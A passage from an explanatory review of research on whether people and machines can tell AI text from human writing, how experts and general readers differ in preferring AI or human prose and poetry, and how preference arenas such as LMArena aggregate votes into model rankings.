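A much bigger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), reports 72,191 judgments by 1,916 human judges and tests of 10 AI judges. Judges saw one response at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. Three tasks used language (image captions, word associations and conversations) and three used vision (for example, naming the main colour of a picture). An earlier manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate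 Humans?*, describes the tasks in detail.

People did only a little better than chance at telling humans from machines in the language tasks. In conversations, they recognised 66% of the human speakers and 47% of the machines, an average of 57%. The figure was also 57% for captions, and it was 53% for word associations.

Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples found clues that people missed. They recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions without seeing the pictures. In word associations, they were right more than 90% of the time. BlenderBot was the hardest chatbot for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier, so its text must have contained plenty of information that people could not use.

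The comparison between human judges and classifiers favours the classifiers because they learned from far more examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave both the same small number of labelled examples, people did better than the classifiers on captions and about as well on conversations. People also beat the trained classifier at judging colour choices.

The judges' level of education made no significant difference. But 33 AI experts recognised machine responses more often than other judges did, and did not differ significantly from them in recognising human ones. If the experts had only been more suspicious, they would also have called more human responses machine-made. They therefore seem to have been somewhat better at telling the two apart, though their advantage was much smaller than that of Russell and colleagues' five readers.

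In a separate live version, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at once and identified the machine every time. The model's replies sometimes stated that it was an AI, and their timing and length were also clues. When the researchers instead used a Llama 3 model with its safeguards switched off, the judges began to make mistakes. Most of the machines in the transcripts were at least as old as GPT-3.5, so the results are better evidence of differences between judges than of how human current models seem.

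### Why familiarity with AI often seems not to matter

Experience made a large difference in Russell and colleagues' study, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of chatbot use in live conversations. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experience mattered in one of four conditions. Several differences between the studies help explain these mixed results.

The most important difference between the studies is probably what counts as experience. Zhao and colleagues' group of frequent users includes anyone who uses a chatbot at least a few times a week for any purpose. Someone who asks it for recipes qualifies but has little reason to study its prose. Russell and colleagues' non-experts also included people who used AI for things other than writing, and this use did not help them recognise AI text. The experts regularly worked on text they knew was AI-written, so their jobs had in effect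 given them thousands of labelled examples.

The judges also read different material. Readers of an article of several hundred words have many chances to notice an overused word or a formulaic ending. Jones and Bergen's interrogators typically saw a handful of short messages, and some of the models had been instructed to use slang, which makes knowing how ChatGPT normally writes less useful.

Whether frequent users recognise AI text better than infrequent users can depend on the age of the model. GPT-4's answers were conspicuously long, and in Zhao and colleagues' study infrequent users noticed this as well as frequent users did. With GPT-5, length no longer helped. Frequent users were better at finding the AI's answer, and their choices followed punctuation and typos instead. But they had no clear advantage when asked to find the human answer, so the benefit also depended on the wording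 of the task.

Some reports that people cannot recognise AI text are also weaker than they look. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants to rate news fragments and concluded that people cannot reliably distinguish AI text from human writing. About 98% of the fragments came from AI, so only about 50 of the 2,318 judgments would have been of human-written text, which is a small sample for that conclusion. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. 2,318 judgments would average about two per participant, but the paper reports a median of 12.

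Loth and colleagues found that participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). If that holds up, there are real differences between readers here too that the average does not show.

### Whether people can learn it

If judges miss AI text because they fail to use the clues in it, training should help, provided that it teaches clues that still work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's text from human writing. Training with brief instructions or examples before the test raised accuracy only to about 55%.

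Feedback after every answer seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages each. The passages were about 100 words long. One in each pair came from a collection of Czech texts, and GPT-4o wrote the other by continuing the start of the same human text in the same style. The researchers told randomly chosen participants after each pair whether they had been right, but gave no advice about what to look for.

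The group with feedback became more accurate and better at judging its own accuracy. Participants started with mistaken ideas about AI text, such as expecting its style to be rigid. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Milička and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so their result is better evidence that practice causes improvement than any comparison between light and heavy users of AI.

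Zhang and colleagues also gave judges a round of practice with feedback and then tested them without it, but had less success. Accuracy rose slightly in most tasks, for example from 57.5% to 62% at recognising human eye movements, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The practice round was short, and the tasks gave judges much less to learn from, because a response such as a single associated word has no style.

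More practice in one sitting does not always help. In Loth and colleagues' study, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments but declined after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. The cues people learn can also go out of date, as they did for the readers who still looked for GPT-4's long answers in GPT-5's text.

### What is known about newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with human experts and 2026 models. But *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) suggests that people can still spot AI text when its users make no effort to hide it. Human raters looked for AI-written answers to online surveys, and their suspicions largely agreed with other signs of AI use. The paper attributes their success mainly to a lack of evasive tactics and suggests it may not last.

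There is much more evidence about machine readers, and it shows that recent AI text still contains clues to its origin. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave language models single documents and asked who had written them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Accuracy was only slightly lower on stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

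The choice of judge matters as much among language models as among people. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) gave the same texts to three generations of models. The oldest were right about 52% of the time, the middle generation about 60%, and the newest about 94%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 99.2%. Researchers who had used only the oldest models as judges might have concluded that the texts were indistinguishable from human writing.

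Text from newer models is somewhat harder to recognise. The machine judges in that comparison averaged 80% accuracy on texts by Llama 3.3 70B and 73% on texts by Claude Opus 4.7. So far, the best machine judges have improved by more than enough to offset this. It is unknown whether people who edit AI drafts every day have also kept pace.

Even the best readers have trouble when a person and a machine have both worked on a text. In a sample used by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 96.5% of fully AI-written documents, but only 81% of those where a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose. The researchers counted all such prose as AI-written, including a set of lightly edited documents in which the AI had typically changed 2% of the words. A judge who calls one of those documents human is wrong by the study's definition, though most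 readers would probably agree with the judge.

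## When experts and general readers prefer different writers

Judges can be wrong about whether a machine or a person wrote a story, but there is no correct answer about which story they should prefer. When experts and general readers disagree about which text is better, researchers can therefore only work out what each group responded to, not which group is right.

### Fifty authors and two groups of readers

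Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They asked AI models and 28 writers from graduate creative-writing programmes to imitate each author's style in excerpts of up to 450 words, each based on a description of a real passage. The writers got the same instructions as the models, including 20 sample passages, and had no time limit.

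Readers then compared unlabeled pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by an AI. For some pairs, they chose the better-written excerpt. For others, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The writers also served as the expert readers, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments.

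The researchers first tested three models using the written instructions alone (prompting). They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

| AI writer | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers | Style, experts | Style, general readers |
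|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

For the three prompted models together, the odds ratio for quality was 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among general readers. This means experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. Experts therefore picked the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold.

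The experts' preferences also varied widely by model, which the average doesn't show. They clearly preferred the human writers to GPT-4o and Gemini. For Claude, the 95% interval for its share of the experts' choices runs from 33% to 54%, so they may have had no preference. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how experts would judge current ones.

Fine-tuning changed the experts' preferences much more than the general readers'. Experts chose GPT-4o's writing for quality 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% after, while the general readers' rate rose only from 62% to 70%. The gap between the groups shrank from 43 points to 12. Some of the change may have other causes, since the second test used only 30 of the 50 authors and the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts.

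The AI was compared with talented writers who were imitating other authors. Its win over a creative-writing graduate's imitation of Han Kang is therefore a smaller achievement than a win over Han Kang's own writing would be.

### What the experts objected to

Chakrabarty and colleagues propose that experts penalise the recognisable habits of AI prose, such as clichés, and that fine-tuning removes those habits. The experts' written reasons fit this explanation. One complained that Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz spelled out feelings that the original left readers to infer. Another praised the distinctive narrative voice of a fine-tuned imitation of Tony Tulathimutte.

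The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Among the prompted excerpts, the experts' estimated chance of choosing an excerpt fell from 69% at a Pangram score of 0.1 to 31% at 0.9, while general readers' rose from 44% to 56%. But Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score does little more than separate AI excerpts from human ones. The experts' dislike of high-scoring text therefore largely repeats the finding that they disliked the AI's text.

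A more direct test measured the clichés in each excerpt. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés, and two of the researchers kept the phrases that both considered clichés. The share of words in those phrases accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. All three text features in the analysis together accounted for about a quarter, so most of the link remains unexplained.

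After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of the link. The proposal predicts this, but Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts (3%), so there was hardly any link left to explain.

### Experts who were also competitors

The expert readers compared their colleagues' excerpts, never their own, with those of a machine that might one day compete with them for readers. They had similar training and had worked on the same kind of assignment, so they may also have shared ideas about what a good answer looks like.

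The experts' choices could reflect a bias against text they recognised as AI-written. Simple loyalty to other writers can't explain all the results, because the same experts preferred the fine-tuned AI. Some experienced readers recognise AI text very reliably, so the experts may have spotted the prompted excerpts and marked them down. Once fine-tuning removed the signs, they would no longer have known which excerpt to mark down. Dislike of AI therefore predicts the same reversal as dislike of clichés. Asking readers which excerpt they believed was AI-written would help to separate the two explanations, as would a panel of experts who had written none of the human texts.

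### Varied taste or inattention

The two groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. The table gives kappa, their agreement beyond chance.

| Condition and question | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 0.54 | 0.26 |

A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers who saw the same prompted pair picked the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. Two experts judging the quality of fine-tuned text agreed roughly 84% of the time. The experts therefore mostly agreed on which pairs the AI had won and which it had lost, and their 58% preference for the AI did not come from near-indecision on every pair.

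Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement among general readers and attribute it to diverse tastes, but inattention would also produce low agreement. The researchers asked for two or three sentences of explanation with every choice, and excluded people whose explanations were AI-written or who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. The 30-second minimum was lenient, since two full-length excerpts total about 900 words and reading them in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute.

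Careless readers who choose at random can't create a preference, because they pull the result towards 50%. If a third of the general readers had chosen at random, the rest would have had to pick the fine-tuned AI 80% of the time to produce the observed 70%. Skimming is a more serious possibility, because skimmers may consistently favour smooth, easy prose and so produce a majority for the AI without reading much. The required explanations make skimming less likely but don't rule it out.

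Readers outside Prolific have also preferred AI prose overall. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabeled human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

### Famous poets against ChatGPT

The best-known result of this type comes from poetry. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery recruited people who were not poetry experts. In the first experiment, each participant read poems by one of ten famous poets and ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of that poet, then guessed whether a person or the AI had written each poem. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones.

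In the second experiment, a new group of 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Five poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and five were by ChatGPT. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the ratings of the 230 participants who were told nothing about the authors. On a seven-point scale of how good each poem was, ChatGPT's poems averaged 5.30 and the poets' averaged 4.18.

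Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts preferred the AI's poems because the poems were simpler, and that these readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. The explanation is plausible, since Chaucer wrote in the fourteenth century and Eliot is famously hard. If it is right, the ratings may measure how accessible a poem is on one quick reading as much as how good it is. Davis (2024), a computer scientist, gave the opposite verdict in a reply to the study titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

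Rating poems one at a time may also favour the AI. Earlier research reviewed in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found that AI poems had a weaker vocabulary than human ones and resembled one another more. Someone who reads only five AI poems has little chance to notice the repetition, but a reader who has seen hundreds may tire of it. This may be one reason experts and newcomers judge the same text differently.

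Readers with some literary education may still fail to recognise a machine's poem. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each read three poems by established poets and three by a language model. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's as human. Neither figure differs clearly from the 50% expected from guessing. But the test measured only recognition, so these readers might still have preferred one set of poems to the other.

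### What readers believe about the author

Porter and Machery also told one group of participants that named poets had written all ten poems and another group that an AI had written them all. Both groups read the same poems, but the first group rated them 0.81 points higher.

Readers who get no label form their own beliefs about who wrote a text, and those beliefs correlate just as strongly with their ratings. Chen and colleagues found that participants who were told nothing about authorship rated poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they thought were AI-written, after allowing for differences between the poems. People may enjoy a poem more because they think a person wrote it, or they may conclude that a person wrote it because they enjoyed it.

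The same link appears in a much larger test with pictures. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made, and 9,152 of them also chose a favourite that they had judged. They judged their favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made only 55% of the time. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four-fifths of those people believed a human had made it.

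People who described art as their job or greatest passion correctly identified the source of 67% of the pictures, compared with 59% for those who knew nothing about art. But the link between liking a picture and believing a human made it was about as strong in the first group as among everyone else.

Chen and colleagues also cite research in which an AI label made news headlines seem less credible, so a label may reduce readers' trust in what a text says as well as their enjoyment of how it is written.

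In the poetry study, the label effect was smaller than the AI poems' lead of 1.12 points. If the two effects simply add up, the AI poems would still have led by about 0.3 points with correct labels. The lead might have shrunk less if the human label had not also carried a famous poet's name.

These findings complicate the comparison of experts with general readers. Removing the labels makes a test blind only for people who can't recognise the source. If the creative-writing graduates could often tell which excerpt was the AI's and the Prolific readers could not, only the Prolific readers were in effect judging blind. Part of the 43-point gap over GPT-4o's prompted prose could then reflect the experts' beliefs about who wrote each excerpt, even if both groups had the same taste in prose.

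### Experts who disagree with experts

Whether experts prefer human or AI writing can depend on the kind of text. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues had panels of specialists score Russian texts by people and by models from 2024, mostly on a scale from 0 to 2. On literary texts, the human baseline averaged 1.55 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 1.41. On advice, the human baseline averaged 1.52 and Claude 1.71.

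Experts also differ from one another on the same task. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored AI-generated business proposals on points such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers used a small language model to predict each specialist's scores. Without any examples to learn from, it predicted one specialist's exact score 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. This gap suggests that the nine were not applying a common standard, though it measures disagreement only indirectly and may partly reflect differences in the proposals they scored.

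When Lin and colleagues added each specialist's stated criteria to the background information they used to adjust the model, its predictions got worse for seven of the nine specialists. The specialists may rely on judgment they can't easily put into words. They also described their criteria only after scoring, so some descriptions may have been rationalisations.

A clear overall majority can hide such differences. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared the original titles of 50 medical papers with ChatGPT's alternatives and chose ChatGPT's title 61.8% of the time. Sixteen raters preferred the AI's titles overall and five preferred the human ones. If the researchers had picked three of these raters at random, the chance that most of them preferred the human titles would have been about one in eight.

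## Who votes in preference arenas and what one ranking hides

In the studies of poems, stories and titles, researchers chose what their judges would read. Visitors to a preference arena write their own prompts, and the site turns all their votes into one ranking.

### From prompt to score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site has picked, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a draw or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

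A model's plain win rate would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single strength, θ, and predicts how often model i beats model j from the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The site calculates the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. Suppose models A, B and C get strengths of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. A should then beat B 60% of the time, B should beat C 60% of the time, and A should beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared A with C. LMArena displays strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 70 points means winning about 60% of the time.

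The formula assumes that a model's strength is the same for every voter, prompt and opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested part of this assumption on 1.8 million LMArena votes. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes between the two, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes between related models were generally more one-sided than the scores predicted.

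One explanation is that related models share most features, so voters compare them on the few that differ. Differences between voters could have the same effect. If some people love a model family's chatty style and others hate it, their tastes split the vote when a model from that family is compared with one from outside it, but matter much less when both models are from the family. LMArena's data can't separate these explanations. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for the problem, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

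### How the mix of voters can decide the order

Disagreement between groups of voters can distort the ranking more. Suppose programmers choose model A over model B 65% of the time, and everyone else chooses A 40% of the time. If programmers cast 60% of the votes, A wins 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55% of all votes. If they cast 20%, A wins 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 40% = 45%.

On LMArena's scale, A would go from 35 points ahead of B to 35 points behind, even though the models and each voter's preferences stayed the same. The lead switches when programmers cast 40% of the votes.

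### What is known about the voters

LMArena's voters are anonymous, and its public data don't include their age, country or occupation. In a January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, the company reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described the site as home to a large community of "model enthusiasts". Both descriptions could be right, since enthusiasts may vote much more often than other users.

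LMArena published statistics on votes from April to July 2025. Users wrote in more than 100 languages, and slightly over half of the recent prompts were in English. About a third counted as hard prompts. Roughly 70% of votes were the first in a session, but one session included 118 votes.

Counting later votes as well as first votes lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. People who keep voting may have different tastes from those who vote once. But the conversations also differ, because the site shows the winning answer from one round to the models in the next.

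A few very active users can strongly influence results on smaller sites. *3D Arena* (2025), where people compare computer-generated 3D objects, had 123,243 votes from 8,096 users. About 62% of the users had voted ten times or fewer, so together they cast at most about 40% of the votes. The paper presents these numbers as evidence of broad engagement, which describes the users more accurately than the votes.

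Other arenas attract a different public. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies how formatting and length affect votes, using about 137,000 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government.

### Voters also choose the questions

Prompts on LMArena almost never recur across different pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. So if doctors and students rank the models differently, they may have different tastes or may have asked different questions.

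Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, had better information about voters. The AI data company Scale gives its contributors free access to many models and occasionally asks them to compare two answers. The researchers took each person's latest job title from their résumé and used a language model to sort the titles into 12 professions.

Professionals asked harder questions about their own fields than other people did. Of medical professionals' prompts about medicine, 61% counted as highly difficult, as did 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law. Medical professionals asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people more often asked about exercise, sleep and skin conditions.

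People in different professions also preferred different models, even after Gu and colleagues accounted for the topic of the prompt. In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on who votes, but it doesn't show that engineers would judge the same two answers differently. Coding is a broad topic, and an engineer who asks about server infrastructure gives the models a different task from a beginner who asks about a spreadsheet. The data set is also so large that even a small effect of profession would be statistically significant.

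### Older and younger voters

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 participants from the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and politics, and divided them into 22 overlapping groups, such as Americans aged 18 to 34 or British Labour supporters.

Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to both models. They then picked a winner overall and on each of four qualities, with ties allowed. The researchers weighted the results to match census data, which keeps an over-represented group from dominating the ranking.

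They also calculated how far a model's rank within each group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and came first overall, with an estimated 96% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The winner was therefore fairly certain, but a British buyer choosing between the next few models would need to know who would use them.

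Some of these shifts are noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only about 130 to 190 per model on average. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in score could move one of them several places. But the groups were similar in size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

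HUMAINE participants chose their own topics, which makes it harder to tell whether older people judged the same answers differently or talked about different things. Participants mostly looked for information, and only 2.4% of conversations were about technical assistance, while roughly 30% of comparisons in Scale's data were about coding. A model that excels at programming would have had little opportunity to show it in HUMAINE.

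The overall ranking also hides how a model's rank varies from one quality to another. Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test a model's safety, so voters had little evidence on which to judge it.

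All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants and sells access to people like them. Prolific would benefit if AI developers decided that arenas with self-selected visitors were inadequate. But HUMAINE's participants had also chosen to join Prolific. Census weights don't correct for differences between them and people of the same age, ethnicity and politics who would never sign up.

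### Disagreements between languages

LMArena's public data identifies groups of voters only by the language of their prompts. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues compared voters who wrote prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, using 37,109 votes on 23 models (*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, 2026). About 71% of these votes were on English prompts.

The researchers calculated a reversal rate for each pair of models. Their published figures match the chance that two randomly chosen votes on the pair come from languages whose majorities favour opposite models. The five pairs with the most disagreement had rates of 42% to 47%, close to the maximum of 50%. However, the measure ignores the size of each majority, so it treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a landslide.

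The samples for these pairs are also very small. In the pair with the highest rate, English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other three groups preferred Gemini, based on 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. Even if nobody had any preference, the three smaller groups would all differ from the English group by chance in about one pair out of eight, or roughly 30 of the 253 possible pairs. The five most extreme pairs are therefore weak evidence of real disagreement.

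Rankings can also differ between languages because of the models' abilities rather than the voters' tastes. If a model writes worse Polish than English, Polish users are right to rank it lower, and the English-dominated ranking misleads them.

### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

Khalaf and colleagues want to replace the single ranking with a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that a model drawn at random from the lottery wins at least half the time on average against any fixed opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 1. Otherwise, several models may share the probability, and these form a top tier.

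The researchers explain the method with three imaginary models and two groups of voters. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, by the same margin. No single strength score per model can represent this cycle. With equal numbers of Spanish speakers' votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula would give all three models the same strength and predict a 50% win rate in every match.

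A maximal lottery among the Spanish speakers alone would give each model a third of the probability. In a combined population, a small shift in the English speakers' share of the votes can change the result abruptly. If they cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both other models and gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the two get almost half each.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust version, which chooses the lottery whose worst result in any group is as good as possible. In this example, its most cautious form would give model 1 a probability of two-thirds and model 2 a probability of one-third. That lottery would win at least 40% of the time against any opponent in both groups, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

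On the LMArena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust lottery did better for the worst-served language and modestly worse for the best-served one. This is more convincing evidence of real language differences than the five extreme pairs.

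A lottery suits a company that can spread requests across several models better than it suits someone who has to buy one. The robust version also protects only the groups that the analyst has defined, and LMArena's data cannot be used to protect older voters or doctors.

### Expert votes and expert prompts

Some arenas now publish separate rankings for experts. LMArena launched Arena Expert in November 2025, using only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert scores of 139 models. In the general ranking, Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460, so each should win about half of their matches against each other. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440, which implies that Claude would win about 65%. Models that reason before they answer scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general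 ones, while other models scored a median of 9 points lower.

LMArena attributes the larger gaps to experts' higher standards. Harder questions could also widen the gaps, because two models that both answer an easy question well may not both answer a hard one well. To separate the two explanations, experts and other users would have to judge the same answers.

The site also has rankings by occupation, which Arena (2026) describes as based on prompts associated with each profession. A law student's question about a contract could therefore count towards the legal ranking. This is useful for someone who wants to know which model handles legal questions best, but the people voting may not be lawyers.

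Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, controlled both the voters and the prompts. They recruited 678 people in advertising, marketing and strategy through professional organisations and asked them to compare pairs of AI-written ideas for 100 brands. Their ratings of the 16 models were very close. The best model had a Bradley–Terry strength about 0.45 above the worst, so it would win 61% of matches between the two.

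Even these specialists' favourites differed by country. Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, while participants in Britain and Australia ranked it lower and tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. The prompts came from the same set in every country, so the voters' choice of questions can't explain the difference. The difference may still be due to chance, because the models were so close, and Bhat and colleagues warn that rankings within subgroups may be unstable.

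### When individual verdicts change but the ranking does not

Bakshi and colleagues note that earlier research by Chatbot Arena's founders found that the site's votes agreed with expert judgment. Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers helps explain how two groups can agree well overall but disagree on many individual items. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, even though they reached opposite verdicts on 9.2% of the items where each group was unanimous.

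Those items are a favourable selection from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. On the rest, at least one pool was split, so the result depends on how the analyst handles split votes. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all items, depending on the rule. The ranking stayed the same even under the rule that produced 29.8%. Only one of the five rules Jha tried changed it, and that rule systematically favoured whichever answer appeared first.

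Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, another dataset with six models. The benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items, and again the ranking did not change.

A ranking can stay the same despite many reversals because they partly cancel out. If crowdworkers reverse the experts' verdict in 92 of 1,000 comparisons between two models, and 46 of those reversals help each model, neither win rate changes. If 60 help one model and 32 help the other, each win rate changes by only 2.8 percentage points.

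### How likely a swap is

In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Whether a shift of that size changes the ranking depends on how close the models are, since two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap. Jha uses a standard deviation of 2.6 points for this relative change.

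The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart. If the relative change follows a normal bell curve centred on zero, the chance of a swap is

1 − Φ(0.8 / 2.6) = 1 − Φ(0.31) ≈ 38%

where Φ is again the share of the curve below a given point. These two models could easily have traded places, so the unchanged ranking involved some luck. By the same calculation, neighbours need to be about 4.3 points apart before the chance of a swap falls to 5%.

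Jha then estimated what would happen with more models, spread evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points. Each additional model brings neighbours closer together. If each neighbouring pair independently has a chance p of swapping, the chance of at least one swap among K models is 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1). This formula closely reproduces Jha's figures.

| Number of models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
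|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The probability rises quickly because there are more pairs and each pair is more likely to swap. This is the probability of any change in the order, however small. With ten models, the calculation implies an average of fewer than two swaps between neighbours, so the order stays mostly the same.

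The estimate assumes that the effect of switching pools would be just as large for other models, follows a bell curve, and is independent from one model to the next. Jha had only six models on which to check these assumptions. Repeatedly resampling the real data gave a 28% chance that the two pools' rankings would differ, which Jha takes as support for the 0.28 in the table.

That match is probably a coincidence. The table assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, for which the formula gives a chance of about 0.6. The figure of 0.86 for ten models is therefore only a rough guide, but it is still true that the order depends more on who votes when the models are closer in score.

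Public leaderboards are usually much longer and more crowded than Jha's. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top. Arena shows a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the statistical uncertainty in its score. This range helps readers judge the noise among current voters, but it can't show how the order would change with a different group of voters.

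### Which humans an LLM judge agrees with

Developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person, because it is cheaper and faster. They usually check it by measuring how often it agrees with human verdicts. This check compares verdicts item by item, so reversals can't cancel out as they do in a ranking.

Jha had three LLM judges compare answers from MultiPref, showing each pair in both orders. The table covers the items where the judge gave the same verdict both times.

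| LLM judge | Agreement with expert majority | Agreement with crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

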